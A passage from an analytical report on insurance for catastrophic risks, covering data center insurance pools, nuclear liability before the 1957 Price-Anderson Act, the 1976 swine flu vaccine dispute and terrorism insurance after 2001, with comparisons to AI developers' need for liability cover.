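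Brokers also set up pools, in which a group of insurers agrees in advance to cover projects on common terms. Marsh launched one called Nimbus in June 2025, which now offers up to $2.7 billion, including cover for delays and business interruption. Aon's pool grew faster:

- In January 2026 Aon raised the limit from $1.5 billion to $2.5 billion, according to Insurance Journal's *Aon Expands Data Center Lifecycle Insurance Program to $2.5B* (2026).
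- In April it raised the limit to $3.5 billion and extended the program to existing data centers, which helps with the awkward handover between construction and operation.
- In July Aon (2026) announced a limit of $5 billion.

The maximum coverage a client could buy through Aon's program more than tripled in about six months. A client probably can't add the two brokers' limits together, because some of the same insurers may be in both pools.

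The owner or its captive usually pays the first part of any loss, and groups of insurers cover successive layers above that. In a $4 billion program, for example, the owner might pay the first $100 million, one group of insurers the next $900 million, and other groups the remaining $3 billion. Insurers in the top layers pay only in a year with very large losses.

Some insurers offer cover in exchange for safer buildings. Kunt said that companies seeking higher coverage limits have to turn to insurers such as FM Global, which is known for its strict design requirements. Such requirements can change what a company builds without stopping it from building.

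Investors outside the insurance industry have been slower to provide capital. Singh's *Why insurers are turning to hedge funds* cites a Financial Times report that insurers have considered selling catastrophe bonds to provide up to $1 billion of cover for one data center or a group of them. Investors in these bonds earn interest, but if a specified disaster happens, the insurer uses some or all of their money to pay claims. Brokers and a large property insurer told the newspaper in April that lenders were driving the idea because they couldn't get enough cover.

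At the end of August, brokers and reinsurers were still developing these bonds, according to Swiss Re Institute. Swiss Re executives said at an industry meeting in Monte Carlo in September that outside capital had to make economic sense, according to Artemis' *Data centre opportunity for ILS capital must be effective* (2026). A $1 billion bond would cover only 2% of a campus the size of Hyperion.

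### Whether the shortage has stopped a project

There appears to be no recorded case of a data center being delayed, made smaller or refinanced because its builder couldn't get enough insurance. Swiss Re Institute, S&P Global Ratings and ENR all describe the gap in coverage in detail, but none of them names such a case. S&P wrote that insurability directly affects financing costs and whether projects are viable, and Blum and Lederer wrote that it affects how quickly projects can be financed. Both are general claims.

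Many data center projects are late for reasons other than insurance. Swiss Re Institute cites figures showing that close to 40% of the data centers due in 2026 were at risk of finishing late, and that in April builders had not yet started on more than 60% of those due in 2027. It attributes the delays to permits and to shortages of skilled workers and critical components. S&P Global (2026) called power the dominant constraint on growth. Swiss Re sells insurance, so it would have had good reason to mention a shortage of cover if it knew of projects waiting for it.

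Insurance may be becoming more of a problem, though. *Data centers have an insurance problem* (McDonnell, 2026) describes sceptical insurers as the latest problem for developers, on top of hardware shortages, angry neighbours and slow permits. A shortage of insurance could also be hard to detect. A bank and a builder have no reason to announce that they failed to agree on insurance, and a builder who abandons a site for several reasons may mention only the one its neighbours already know about.

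The guarantees are the best evidence that the shortage has had any effect. They suggest that lenders did care about losses above the insured limits, and that builders found another way to satisfy the lenders, as South Korean refiners did by using Iranian cover. But lenders might have asked for guarantees anyway, because they also worry that a tenant will stop paying rent.

If the insurance shortage raises costs, frontier developers will probably pay part of the increase through higher computing prices, but the effect looks small. An extra quarter of a percentage point of interest on a $14 billion loan would add $35 million a year to the expenses of a site that cost $20 billion to build.

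### Why model liability is harder to insure

An insurer can roughly estimate the maximum loss at a data center, because physical damage is limited to the property on the site. That maximum is high, and lost income makes it harder to estimate, but engineers can measure the distance between buildings and look up how often tornadoes strike the county. The harm from an AI model has no such maximum, and nobody has comparable data on where it will occur.

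Lenders also require builders to buy insurance, or find a substitute that a bank will accept, before they provide the money, which gives insurers a large and dependable group of customers for data center policies. No one routinely requires this of a developer about to release a model. Swiss Re expects annual data center premiums to rise from about $10.6 billion to $24.2 billion by 2030, according to Business Recorder. Aon has called data centers "the insurance market's biggest ever opportunity", according to the Journal's October article, reprinted by Hindustan Times.

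Aon's program has a $5 billion limit, which is 100 times that of Munich Re's AI policy and about 17 times the highest reported figure for OpenAI's cover. According to Testudo, model developers also want billions in cover. So far, though, banks' insistence on insurance has done more to produce it than developers' demand has.

Data center insurers haven't yet had to pay for a disaster. Kunt thought they could absorb a loss of $2 billion or $2.5 billion, but said the industry is reactive and would look harder at prices and terms afterwards. A loss several times larger might make insurers withdraw from half-built sites whose loans still require cover. Until that happens, it won't be clear how much of the construction depends on insurance.

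## Nuclear power before the Price-Anderson Act of 1957

In the 1950s, some American reactor makers and electric utilities that planned to run reactors said publicly that they would stop work unless somebody else covered the cost of a catastrophe. No AI developer appears to have said this. Congress protected the companies in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, and Trout and colleagues now count commercial nuclear power among the developments that insurance enabled. The industry may not have stalled without the Act, though, because companies were already building reactors while they threatened to stop.

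### The risk that companies took on in 1954

During the Second World War, the managers of the atomic bomb project agreed to protect their contractors against claims from nuclear accidents, according to the Department of Energy (2021). After the war, the government kept a monopoly on reactors until the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which let private companies own and run them. The companies needed a license from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a federal agency that had to both promote and regulate nuclear power.

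According to *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984), a history written for the Atomic Energy Commission's successor as regulator, licensees leased their nuclear fuel from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) but had to free the government from liability for any damage the fuel caused, even if it was faulty. The AEC could protect the contractors who ran its own plants, but it could not insure a private licensee.

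The 1954 law didn't require licensees to buy insurance either, so a utility could in principle have run a reactor with none. A lack of insurance could therefore stop a reactor only if the utility or one of its business partners refused to proceed without coverage.

Before the law passed, Francis McCune, who ran General Electric's atomic products division, told Congress that an accident could cost more than the assets of any contractor or insurer. He wanted the government to cover whatever private insurers would not. Congress postponed the question because no private reactor would be running for years.

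### What the insurers offered

By March 1955 the AEC had given ten insurance executives security clearance to study its reactor records. They concluded that a catastrophe was unlikely but would be more serious than anything then known in industry. That October they thought insurers could probably offer $25 million of liability cover for each plant.

No single insurer could have covered a reactor, so insurers formed three pools. By May 1956 the pools expected to offer $60 million to $65 million of coverage for each site. Other American industries had never been able to get more than $15 million.

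The pools began selling insurance before the government offered any help. One of them issued its first policy in March 1957, six months before the Act, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society. The pools had already quoted yearly premiums of $130,000 for the Yankee plant in Massachusetts and $250,000 for Commonwealth Edison's much larger Dresden plant in Illinois. They also planned to return a large part of the premiums after ten years if losses stayed small.

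Above $40 million, each extra million dollars of cover cost as little as a fortieth of the price of the first million. Utilities could not buy more because the pools had run out of capacity, not because of the price.

### The Brookhaven study

Nobody knew how large the worst accident might be, and the estimates kept growing. In June 1956 the AEC told Congress that if a 200-megawatt plant released all its fission products (the radioactive material that builds up in the fuel), property damage could reach $900 million.

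In March 1957 researchers at the government-funded Brookhaven National Laboratory finished a fuller study, known by its document number, WASH-740. In their scenario, a plant of 100 to 200 megawatts stood about 30 miles from a major city. It had run for 180 days, long enough to build up nearly its full stock of fission products, when half of them escaped into the air. The researchers calculated where the radioactive cloud would go by day and night, in dry weather and rain, and with particles of different sizes.

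The accident might kill between zero and 3,400 people and injure up to 43,000. It might cause between $500,000 and about $7 billion in property damage. The upper estimate was nearly eight times the AEC's estimate nine months earlier for a plant of similar size, even though the Brookhaven researchers assumed that only half the radioactive material escaped. The insurance pools' $60 million would have covered less than 1% of the $7 billion.

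The researchers were much less sure how likely such an accident was. Some experts refused to give a number. The others put the chance of a major release at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion per reactor per year, and the researchers warned that such figures had "no demonstrable basis in fact".

Even at the most pessimistic of those odds, a 1-in-100,000 chance each year of $7 billion in damage, the expected cost was $70,000 a year, little more than a quarter of the premium that the pools quoted for Dresden. GE and the utilities had good reason not to go ahead uninsured on the strength of that average. The probability was a guess, and an accident at one reactor, a small part of a large business, could destroy the whole company.

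When the AEC re-examined the estimates in 1964 and 1965, it told Congress that damages would be no lower and might be substantially higher. The historian Johnson (1990) reports in *Nuclear Power and the Price-Anderson Act* that the AEC kept the working papers from the public until 1973.

### What the companies threatened to do

The threats concerned different stages of the work. Consolidated Edison, the New York utility, threatened only not to operate its reactor. Its president, Hudson Searing, told Congress in 1955 that the lack of insurance would not slow the reactor planned at Indian Point, because the risk would not arise for three or four years and he expected insurers to have found a solution by then. At a closed seminar with the congressional committee in March 1956, he said that his company would build the reactor but would not fuel it until somebody solved the insurance problem.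 Searing's two statements are fairly consistent, since the danger comes from the fuel, though Mazuzan and Walker call the second a significant change.

Other utilities at the seminar said they would not even begin construction. Philip Sporn, who ran the utility American Gas and Electric, explained why waiting for the insurers might not work. Insurers needed experience with reactors before they would offer more cover, and utilities said they couldn't gain that experience without more cover.

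McCune told Congress in March 1957 that GE would halt work on Dresden if the bill failed again that session. He added that all of GE's civilian nuclear contracts let it stop work if it couldn't get protection from liability.

The pools' policies gave suppliers particular reason to worry. One policy covered the operator and all its suppliers up to a single limit, according to a legal outline in an archive kept by ICAAD, a human rights group. Once the operator had bought the full amount, nobody could buy more. If an accident at Dresden had caused $1 billion of damage, GE could have faced claims for much of the $940 million above the limit, in return for its profit on one reactor.

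The magazine Multinational Monitor (1986) reports that a vice president of Westinghouse, the other big reactor maker, testified that his company would not build even a test reactor without protection. The magazine is critical of the industry, and its article appeared three decades later. Westinghouse also seems to have been less firm in practice. In 1955 it told the AEC that it was willing to wait for further study of insurance, and by December 1956 it had applied for a permit to build a small test reactor.

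### Reactors already under way

Dresden and Indian Point both had construction permits by October 1956, almost a year before the Act, and the utilities were building them. The AEC had also issued a permit that summer for a more experimental reactor on Lake Erie, about 30 miles from Detroit. Walker Cisler, who led that project, had told Congress a few months earlier that insurance against a catastrophe was an "absolute necessity". He pressed ahead without it. (A fourth plant, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, is no guide to private companies' behaviour because the government owned its reactor.)

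The bill to protect the companies was ready in the summer of 1956, but Democrats also wanted the AEC to build reactors itself. When the House rejected that plan in July, the Democrats let the insurance bill lapse. This accidentally created something like a test of whether companies would stop work without protection.

No company appears to have stopped its reactor program because the bill was delayed. The AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, reported that industry representatives had assured him the delay would not impede their programs. But he also told Republican leaders that companies were still investing "in the confident belief that the bill would pass" in the next session. Their spending shows that they would start building without cover if they expected to get it before they needed it, but not that they would have run a reactor without it.

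### What the Act provided

President Eisenhower signed the Price-Anderson Act on September 2, 1957. It required the owner of a large reactor to carry as much private insurance as it could buy, which was then about $60 million. The government would pay claims above that, up to another $500 million. The law capped the total liability of everyone involved, including designers and suppliers, at the sum of these two amounts.

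James Ramey, the congressional committee's staff director, chose the $500 million figure because it was halfway between nothing and $1 billion, with no basis in engineering. The AEC had proposed paying without limit, on the grounds that nobody could calculate a realistic ceiling, but Senator Clinton Anderson feared that budget-minded colleagues would reject an unlimited commitment. Congress kept the figure after the Brookhaven study came out, although the study's worst case was 14 times larger.

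The cap fully protected the companies but only partly protected the public. In a $7 billion accident, victims would have shared $560 million, or 8% of their losses, unless Congress voted them more. Without the Act, they could have sued GE for the rest. According to Johnson, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader later objected that the Act shielded giant companies as well as small suppliers.

The federal government's share of the coverage later shrank and then disappeared. A White House file from the 1970s in the Ford Library shows that the total was still $560 million, but private insurers by then provided $125 million of it. Congress decided in 1975 to replace the government's share with payments from reactor owners, and by 1982 there were enough reactors for those payments to replace it.

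| Who pays | 1957 | Mid-1970s | Now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private insurers | About $60 million | $125 million | $500 million |
| All reactor owners together | Nothing | Nothing | About $15 billion |
| Federal government | $500 million | $435 million | Nothing |
| Total | About $560 million | $560 million | About $15.5 billion |

Under the present scheme, as the reference publisher EBSCO describes it, an accident that costs more than $500 million triggers a charge of up to about $158 million on each of 95 reactors, wherever the accident happened. A 5% surcharge could raise the total to about $16.3 billion. If claims exceeded that total, a presidential commission would recommend what to do.

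The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted a reactor's core, but it had led to only about $28 million in compensated losses by the time Johnson wrote. The insurance pools of 1956 could have paid twice that amount.

### Whether the Act was needed

The government has consistently said that the lack of insurance held back nuclear power. According to the Department of Energy, uncertainty over liability slowed private companies' entry into the industry, and companies might have withdrawn altogether. The White House's *Enrolled Bill H.R. 15323* (1974), a memo on renewing the Act, called the threat of enormous claims "a major, if not fatal, obstacle" to the industry's growth. Neither account is neutral, because the government wanted the industry to grow.

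According to EBSCO, some critics say the Act is a subsidy without which the nuclear industry could not exist. If they are right, the companies were telling the truth when they said they needed it, and the dispute is over whether the public should have paid.

GE's contracts are the best evidence that the threat was serious. A company can exaggerate to a committee without consequence, but GE's paying customers had to agree to a clause that let it abandon them. GE had also raised the problem in 1954, before it had a bill to lobby for.

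However, in January 1956 a panel appointed by the congressional committee and led by the newspaper publisher Robert McKinney found that a lack of insurance could not delay or stop much private activity for at least two or three years. The panel considered a federal insurance program a threat to private enterprise and wanted it only as a last resort. Representative Chet Holifield, the bill's main opponent, mocked companies that had campaigned for private nuclear power and then asked the government for an incentive once they had entered the field.

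The companies also had other reasons to hesitate. Nobody had yet shown that nuclear electricity could compete on price, and engineers were still working out how to make some designs safe. A utility worried about the cost could blame the lack of insurance and lose nothing by asking for protection.

Holifield thought the refusal of "hardheaded insurance companies" to provide full cover was a warning about the reactors. He wanted the government to build them at isolated sites, and he feared that federal protection would encourage companies to take risks near cities. By 1965 he had changed his mind and defended the Act, apparently because he thought the industry had behaved responsibly.

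Mazuzan and Walker fall between the two sides. They call the liability problem a significant impediment to the industry, but also write that when the first bill failed in 1956, there was still time before reactor owners might retreat from their plans.

That seems right, so as far as the record shows, the lack of cover did not stop anyone from building a large reactor before 1957. Without the Act, it would probably have delayed fuel loading at Dresden and Indian Point a few years later, because insurers would not have found nearly enough capacity. Their cover had only about doubled by the mid-1970s, when it was still less than 2% of the Brookhaven study's worst case. Congress acted before anyone had to choose, so it is unclear whether GE would have carried out its threat, or whether a utility as large as Consolidated Edison would have taken the risk after all.

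Even if insurers had refused all coverage, nuclear power might still have gone ahead, because Holifield and his allies had a bill ready that would have had the AEC build the reactors. The lack of insurance might then have affected who owned the reactors more than whether they were built.

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, calls the nuclear arrangements a "successful precedent" and recommends a version of them for AI. The arrangements did get private companies to run reactors. But this doesn't show that AI developers would stop without similar protection, because their position differs in several ways.

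### How AI developers differ

GE and Westinghouse were large, established manufacturers before they sold any reactors. A reactor disaster could have destroyed their other businesses too, while by not building reactors they would have missed only a small, uncertain new market. OpenAI and Anthropic have little business apart from AI, so not building models would end either company almost as surely as a disaster would. Google and Meta are more like GE. If the nuclear case is a guide, we should expect them to be the first developers to demand protection.

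Reactor makers also faced less competitive pressure than AI developers do. McCune told Congress that he didn't see how other companies in the field could reach a different conclusion from GE's. If all of the few suppliers refused to continue, none would lose customers to a rival. An AI developer that paused for lack of cover could lose customers to rivals that continued, and Trout describes the industry as an existential race for market share. The United States was also in a nuclear race with Britain and the Soviet Union, but this mainly frightened politicians, which made the companies' threat to stop more effective.

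The AEC had to persuade private companies to build reactors. Strauss lobbied for the Price-Anderson bill at the White House, and another commissioner told Congress that the reactor program would be delayed without it. AI developers don't need that kind of persuasion, as Anthropic's computing contracts show.

Building a reactor also took years, and the companies faced no liability for a nuclear accident until they loaded the fuel, so they could build while they bargained with Congress. An AI model can cause harm while its developer is still testing it, as the attack on Hugging Face showed, and the developer can release it within months. An AI company therefore has much less time to build before it settles the question of cover.

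Finally, a utility could not run a reactor without the AEC's permission. From 1957 the law made insurance a condition of that permission and required operators to buy as much as private insurers would sell, according to American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that now provides the cover. If the pools had then withdrawn, an operator could have lost its legal right to run the plant, even if it was willing to bear the risk. No similar insurance condition applies to AI developers.

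## The swine flu vaccine of 1976

In the summer of 1976, four American drug companies made about 100 million doses of a flu vaccine but would not bottle them until someone else took on the risk of lawsuits. Unlike the nuclear companies of the 1950s, which had only threatened to stop, the drug companies held back a product that their customer, the federal government, urgently wanted.

### From Fort Dix to the first refusal

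In January 1976, a respiratory illness spread among Army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and on February 4 a sick recruit died after a forced night march. By February 12, laboratories had found a new flu strain in some of the recruits. It resembled the virus that caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about half a million Americans. President Gerald Ford announced on March 24 that he wanted to vaccinate the whole population, and on April 15 he signed a law that provided $135 million for the program.

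*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), which two Harvard professors wrote at the request of the next health secretary, is the fullest account of what followed. On April 8, an official of the Federal Insurance Company told Merck that from July 1 its liability policy would exclude all swine flu claims, including the cost of fighting them in court. The other three manufacturers, Merrell, Parke-Davis and Wyeth, received notices from their insurers on May 1.

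Later that month, Merrell told the health department that it would not take part unless the government promised to reimburse it for all claims except those caused by its own negligence. The Anti-Deficiency Act barred federal agencies from making such open-ended promises, so the department needed a new law. It reluctantly sent a bill to Congress on June 16, and a House subcommittee shelved the bill in early July.

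### What the manufacturers did without insurance

The manufacturers kept producing vaccine after their insurance ended on June 30, but they left it in vats and refused to bottle or label it. They also refused to insure themselves, even temporarily. Getting the vaccine from vats to clinics would take weeks, so each week of waiting delayed the first injections by at least a week. By August 2 the companies had 125 million doses in bulk.

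Vaccine still in a vat can't injure a patient, so the companies could stay in the program without adding to their liability. They did risk losing their production costs, which they later put at $39.4 million in total.

Merrell seemed to go further. On July 15 it told the health department that it would buy no more of the eggs used to grow the virus after July 20, and by the end of the month it had stopped production. But in September Merrell said it had stopped only because it had reached its original quota. If so, it gave up very little. The other three manufacturers promised on July 30 to continue for the immediate future.

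The dispute was the main reason the first delivery slipped from July to October, according to *The Swine Flu Program* (Staats, 1977), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Insurance would not have removed every delay, because Parke-Davis had made two million doses from the wrong virus and researchers were still working out the right dose for children. But Merrell submitted the first batches for government testing only 18 days after the manufacturers got protection in August.

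### Why the insurers refused

The insurers worried less about the vaccine's safety than about the cost of handling complaints, according to *Liability*, Neustadt and Fineberg's chapter on the dispute. Their contracts obliged them to defend the manufacturers in court, even against baseless suits. Staats reports that the limit on an ordinary liability policy normally applied only to claims that ended in a payment. The limit therefore didn't cap what an insurer might spend on lawyers. One insurance company president told Neustadt and Fineberg that his firm faced "unlimited liability" for such costs.

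One insurance official estimated that defending the manufacturers could cost $9.5 billion to $25 billion even if every claim was baseless. That is $47.50 to $125 for each of the 200 million planned doses, which the government had budgeted about 50 cents each to buy. The estimate looks absurd given the history of flu vaccine claims. Between 1970 and 1975, companies distributed more than 70 million doses and faced fewer than 20 claims. The largest settlement was $26,000, and the manufacturers paid all the costs themselves.

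But the insurers were right that this record was a poor guide. By December 1978, people had filed about 3,340 claims over a program that vaccinated somewhat more than 40 million people, a claim rate roughly 300 times the earlier one. The insurers had expected people to be angrier and more likely to sue because the president promoted the campaign on television in an election year. Their estimate of the legal costs still seems far too high. The Justice Department put its costs at only about $170,000 through fiscal year 1977, although most of the claims were still pending and government lawyers were cheaper than private ones.

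The manufacturers also worried about being sued for failing to warn people of the vaccine's risks. In 1974 a federal appeals court had upheld an award of $200,000 to a baby who caught polio after receiving Wyeth's vaccine, because nobody had adequately warned the family of the risk. The government offered to take over the duty to warn people about the swine flu vaccine, but the companies weren't satisfied, since people could still sue them and courts might invent new grounds for liability.

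Insurers were also short of money. Their trade association told officials in July that insurers had lost more than $7 billion worldwide on product liability in 1974 and 1975. Yet health officials did not try to deal with insurers directly before June. They talked to the manufacturers, who had good reason to hope that their insurers would relent.

### Whether the government could have called the bluff

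Some officials had long doubted that liability would drive companies out of vaccines. One told Neustadt and Fineberg that the number of manufacturers had been falling for years for unrelated reasons. In August, after it had its legal protection, Parke-Davis made a similar threat over an ordinary commercial dispute, saying it would start no new batches unless the government extended a delivery deadline. The government agreed.

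The manufacturers were more flexible than their insurers. On July 13 they were willing to try contract wording that went as far as the government's lawyers could go, but the insurers rejected it. Neustadt and Fineberg think that lawyers for three of the four companies might have recommended a similar compromise in May if Merrell had not refused. The government could have gone ahead without Merrell, but officials had assigned it a quarter of production and decided they needed the company.

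The government put much more pressure on the insurers. According to *Legislation*, the next chapter of the study, some observers thought that Health Secretary David Mathews could have forced a compromise on July 13 by locking the insurance representatives in his office with television cameras outside. Mathews scoffed at this and said the representatives were too junior to commit their companies. A week later, members of Congress attacked insurance executives at televised hearings, and the industry came up with three plans for a pool.

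Only one of the plans was complete, and the manufacturers showed interest in it despite its very high price. The insurers then found enough companies to cover the first layer of losses, but nobody in the United States or abroad would cover losses above $12.5 million per manufacturer, and the insurers gave up on July 30. Insurers who only wanted more money would probably have taken the high price, so the lack of capacity looks real. They may also have been holding out for the government to take over the claims, which their association had urged on July 22.

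So the manufacturers would probably have bottled the vaccine that summer if they had insurance, but not otherwise. It is less clear whether they would have kept refusing through the autumn, because they had vats full of vaccine and no other buyer. The government could have waited to find out, but officials thought a pandemic might arrive in the winter. No epidemic came, so waiting would have done no harm and would have spared the people whom the vaccine injured.

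The companies' later behaviour suggests that they objected more to the size and politics of the program than to vaccine liability. Neustadt and Fineberg report that by early 1978 the companies were willing to supply about 30 million doses of flu vaccine without a federal liability law, provided that the states ordered it and took over the duty to warn. In their closing chapter, *Reflections*, they argue that federal flu programs could hardly grow beyond this scale until somebody settled the liability question.

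### The law of August 1976

On August 1 the press began reporting deaths among people who had attended an American Legion convention in Philadelphia, and swine flu was a possible cause. Officials and congressional staff drafted a new bill over a weekend. On August 5 the government's laboratories ruled out swine flu, and a House committee promptly put the bill aside. The Senate then took it up, Ford telephoned the Speaker of the House, and both chambers passed it on August 10. Ford signed it two days later. Neustadt and Fineberg think Congress might never have passed the bill without the scare over what became known as Legionnaires' disease.

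U.S. Congress' *National Swine Flu Immunization Program of 1976* (1976) required anyone injured by the vaccine to claim against the United States instead of the manufacturer. Claimants could use any legal ground that would have worked against the manufacturer, including liability without fault. The government could recover its costs from a manufacturer that had been negligent or had broken its contract. The manufacturers still bore these risks, which they had always said they would accept, and they lost the right to make any profit on the vaccine.

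Insurers came back once the government had taken over the claims. The manufacturers had $230 million of protection against lawsuits by the government. They self-insured the first $10 million, and more than 60 insurers covered the rest for a premium of $8.65 million. The government paid both the $10 million and the premium as production costs, for a total of $18.65 million. Staats thought nearly all of the premium might turn out to be profit for the insurers.

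### Vaccinations, injuries and claims

Clinics gave the first injections on October 1. By December 16 they had vaccinated more than 40 million people, twice as many as in any previous flu season. In November a Minnesota doctor reported that a vaccinated patient had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal paralysis. By December 14 officials knew of 54 cases in ten states, and 30 of those patients had fallen ill within a month of the injection. The government suspended the program two days later and never resumed mass vaccination.

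Scientists estimated in January 1977 that vaccination had raised the risk of the syndrome about elevenfold, to roughly 1 case in 105,000 people, with 1 death in 2 million. For 40 million people, those rates imply about 380 cases and 20 deaths.

| Date | Claims filed so far | Amount that claimants wanted |
|---|---|---|
| December 30, 1976 | 31 | $1.2 million |
| February 4, 1977 | 104 | Almost $11 million |
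| March 31, 1977 | Not given | Over $300 million |
| December 15, 1978 | 3,340 | About $3.2 billion |

The government had paid only 11 of these claims by December 1978, totaling about $36,600, according to GAO (1979). It had denied 326, and claimants had withdrawn 44. The other 2,959 were pending, so the eventual cost was bound to be much higher. In the lawsuits, people with Guillain-Barré syndrome needed to prove only that the vaccine had caused it. The Justice Department was still processing the claims when GAO's *Processing of Claims Resulting From the Swine Flu Program* (1981) examined how long it was taking.

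The $3.2 billion claimed was nearly 60 times the roughly $54 million that the four manufacturers had received for the vaccine by September 1978, though claimants usually ask for far more than they get. Without the law, many of those claims would have been made against the manufacturers.

### Why the refusal was credible, and whether a developer's would be

The companies stood to earn little from the vaccine. GAO reports that the budget assumed 200 million doses at an average of 50 cents. If a company expected to sell 50 million doses at a profit of 5 cents each, it would make $2.5 million. If it also saw a 1-in-500 chance that the insurers' lower estimate of $9.5 billion was right and that it would have to pay a quarter of the bill, its expected cost would be $4.75 million, so it would do better to refuse.

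The same risk would hardly matter to a frontier developer. Anthropic took in more than $4.75 million an hour, on average, in the first nine months of 2026, so a threat to withhold its main models over that risk would be hard to believe. A threat to withhold a product with few customers, such as the less restricted version of Mythos 5, might be more believable because Anthropic would lose less.

The drug companies also had other profitable products to protect. A disastrous vaccine could have used up money they earned from those products, and they could drop the vaccine and keep selling the rest. Google and Meta are in a similar position, although Google couldn't drop its AI models as easily because it builds them into many of its other products. OpenAI and Anthropic are not, because they sell little besides AI.

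The federal government was the vaccine's only buyer and the only institution that could change who got sued. It had promised the vaccine to the whole country and wanted to finish by the end of November, so a refusal would have disrupted its plans. Congress protected vaccine manufacturers again in 2002, when a law shielded companies that made smallpox vaccine and made the United States liable for their negligence (Congressional Research Service, 2002). A frontier developer sells to many customers, and a hospital that wants a model can't rewrite liability law to get it. The developer's position would be closer to the drug companies' if the government urgently needed a particular model, perhaps for defence, and no other model would do.

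Finally, no rival was likely to take the market. GAO counted six establishments licensed to make flu vaccine at the end of 1976, four of which were producing it. A newcomer would have faced the same insurers for the same small profit, and the government could not have come close to its target without all four companies. Frontier developers do not meet this condition, since one that stopped alone would probably lose customers to its rivals. They could make a refusal more credible by stopping together, but an agreement between competitors to withhold products could break antitrust law.

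## Terrorism insurance after September 2001

For most of 2002, owners of large American buildings could buy little or no insurance against terrorism. Congress then created a backstop that made insurers sell it again. Auditors, bank regulators, lobbyists and economists tried to measure the effects, so there are far more numbers for this case than for the nuclear and swine flu disputes, but the estimates differ on how much construction the lack of insurance stopped.

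### How the cover disappeared

Before September 11, 2001, American insurers covered terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. Trout finds it curious that earlier attacks costing hundreds of millions of dollars had not changed this. The September attacks cost insurers about $32.5 billion, then the largest insured loss in history.

Reinsurers, who expected to pay about two-thirds of the claims from the attacks, were the first to stop covering terrorism. Hillman (2002), in *Terrorism Insurance*, told Congress on behalf of the General Accounting Office that insurers thought they could not estimate the frequency or size of future attacks. Insurers can use past storms to model future ones, but terrorists try to avoid detection and cause as much damage as they can. Brown, Cummins and colleagues (2004), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Economic Impact of Federal Terrorism Reinsurance*,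 add that most of the intelligence that might help insurers is secret. Reinsurers could also drop this coverage easily, because no regulator approves their contracts and most came up for renewal at the start of January 2002.

Ordinary insurers then held the whole risk until they could renew their policies, and most states required them to get approval for any change in the wording. The Insurance Services Office, which later wrote the AI exclusions, asked every state for permission to exclude terrorism. By February 22, 2002, 45 states had agreed.

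Regulators mainly wanted to keep insurers solvent. Their national association calculated that a $25 million loss would threaten 886 insurers, about 44% of those selling commercial cover. The exclusion therefore took effect once an attack caused $25 million of damage or 50 serious casualties. Insurers would pay for a bombing that did $20 million of damage but would owe nothing, not even the first $25 million, for one that did $30 million.

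California, Florida, Georgia, New York and Texas, which together made up more than 35% of the commercial market, had not approved the wording that excluded terrorism. One regulator thought its definition of terrorism could cover vandalism, and others worried about small businesses. But these states did not regulate large buyers' policies, so the insurer of a Manhattan tower could still exclude terrorism.

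### Loans that required the missing cover

Terrorism exclusions affected construction through lenders, who usually required insurance on the property that secured a loan, as they do for AI data centers. Lenders' standard requirement was "all-risk" cover, so an owner whose renewed policy excluded terrorism could be in breach of the loan without having missed a payment.

Hillman described an East Coast developer that owned more than 100 ordinary buildings and borrowed from more than 30 lenders. It had paid $1 million a year for $300 million of cover on each property. The renewal would cost $5 million and exclude terrorism. One insurer offered $75 million of separate terrorism cover for $1.125 million. That was not enough cover to replace any of the buildings, so the developer expected to break its loan terms.

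A lack of terrorism cover could stop new projects altogether. A New York contractor said its bank would not finance a 30-story apartment building without such cover, which no insurer would sell it at any price. The contractor typically hired 500 construction workers for a project like this.

One buyer found the $300 million of terrorism cover that his lender wanted, but it cost $6 million a year, eight times his budget for all the building's insurance, so he dropped the purchase. Ignoring the insurer's costs, that price would be fair only if terrorists were likely to destroy the building about once in 50 years. Hardly anyone can have believed the risk was that high, so the price probably reflected how few insurers were selling cover.

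These cases come close to restraint, since the companies wanted to go ahead and lenders stopped them over insurance. But the companies spoke to the General Accounting Office only anonymously, and it could not independently check every account. The explanations it heard were consistent, though. Hillman said the impact on the whole economy was still unclear.

### Adding up the stalled deals

In June 2002 the Mortgage Bankers Association asked its commercial members how the lack of terrorism insurance had affected them. According to *More Than $8 Billion In Commercial Property Deals Killed, Delayed Or Changed* (2002), published by ALTA, an association of title insurers, 25 firms replied. They reported that the lack of coverage had killed $3.7 billion of deals that year and delayed or repriced another $4.5 billion. The effect on lending was great for 44% of them (11 firms) and moderate for 40%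 (10 firms), while 16% (4 firms) saw none.

In September, the Real Estate Roundtable, which represents large property companies, produced a bigger figure. ENR's *Survey* (2002) reported that more than 200 transactions worth $11.5 billion had been canceled or slowed, while *RER Says Development Losses Total $10.5B* (2002) put the total at $10.5 billion. Of the 28 companies that answered the survey, 21 had managed to buy terrorism insurance that year, though most of their policies excluded chemical, biological and radiological attacks. On October 1, President George W. Bush said that more than $15.5 billion of construction was not going forward for lack of insurance.

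The organisations behind these surveys wanted a backstop. Site Selection (2002) named the mortgage bankers among the groups pushing for one, and the bankers later cited their survey in a campaign to renew the Act. *MBA Pushes for Terrorism Insurance Renewal* (2003) described the whole $8.2 billion as canceled or delayed, although some of those deals had only changed in price.

The totals also mix construction with sales of existing buildings and loans on them. When the Act passed, the Business Roundtable, a lobby for large companies, hoped that nearly $4 billion of construction would return, along with much of a separate sum of about $15 billion in real estate transactions. If that $15 billion was the president's figure, most of it may not have been construction. Some deals that one lender turned down may also have found money from another.

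The economy is a bigger problem. The country was recovering from a recession, and *Mortgage Bankers Assoc.: Lack of Terror Bill Costs $8.2B* (2002) acknowledged that the slump explained part of the $8.2 billion. *The Changing Paradigm in Commercial Real Estate* (2003), from the FDIC, the agency that insures bank deposits, refers to "unprecedented declines" in the fundamentals of commercial property. Premiums for ordinary insurance had also been rising since 2000, before the attacks, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. P/C Rates Still Increasing* (2002).

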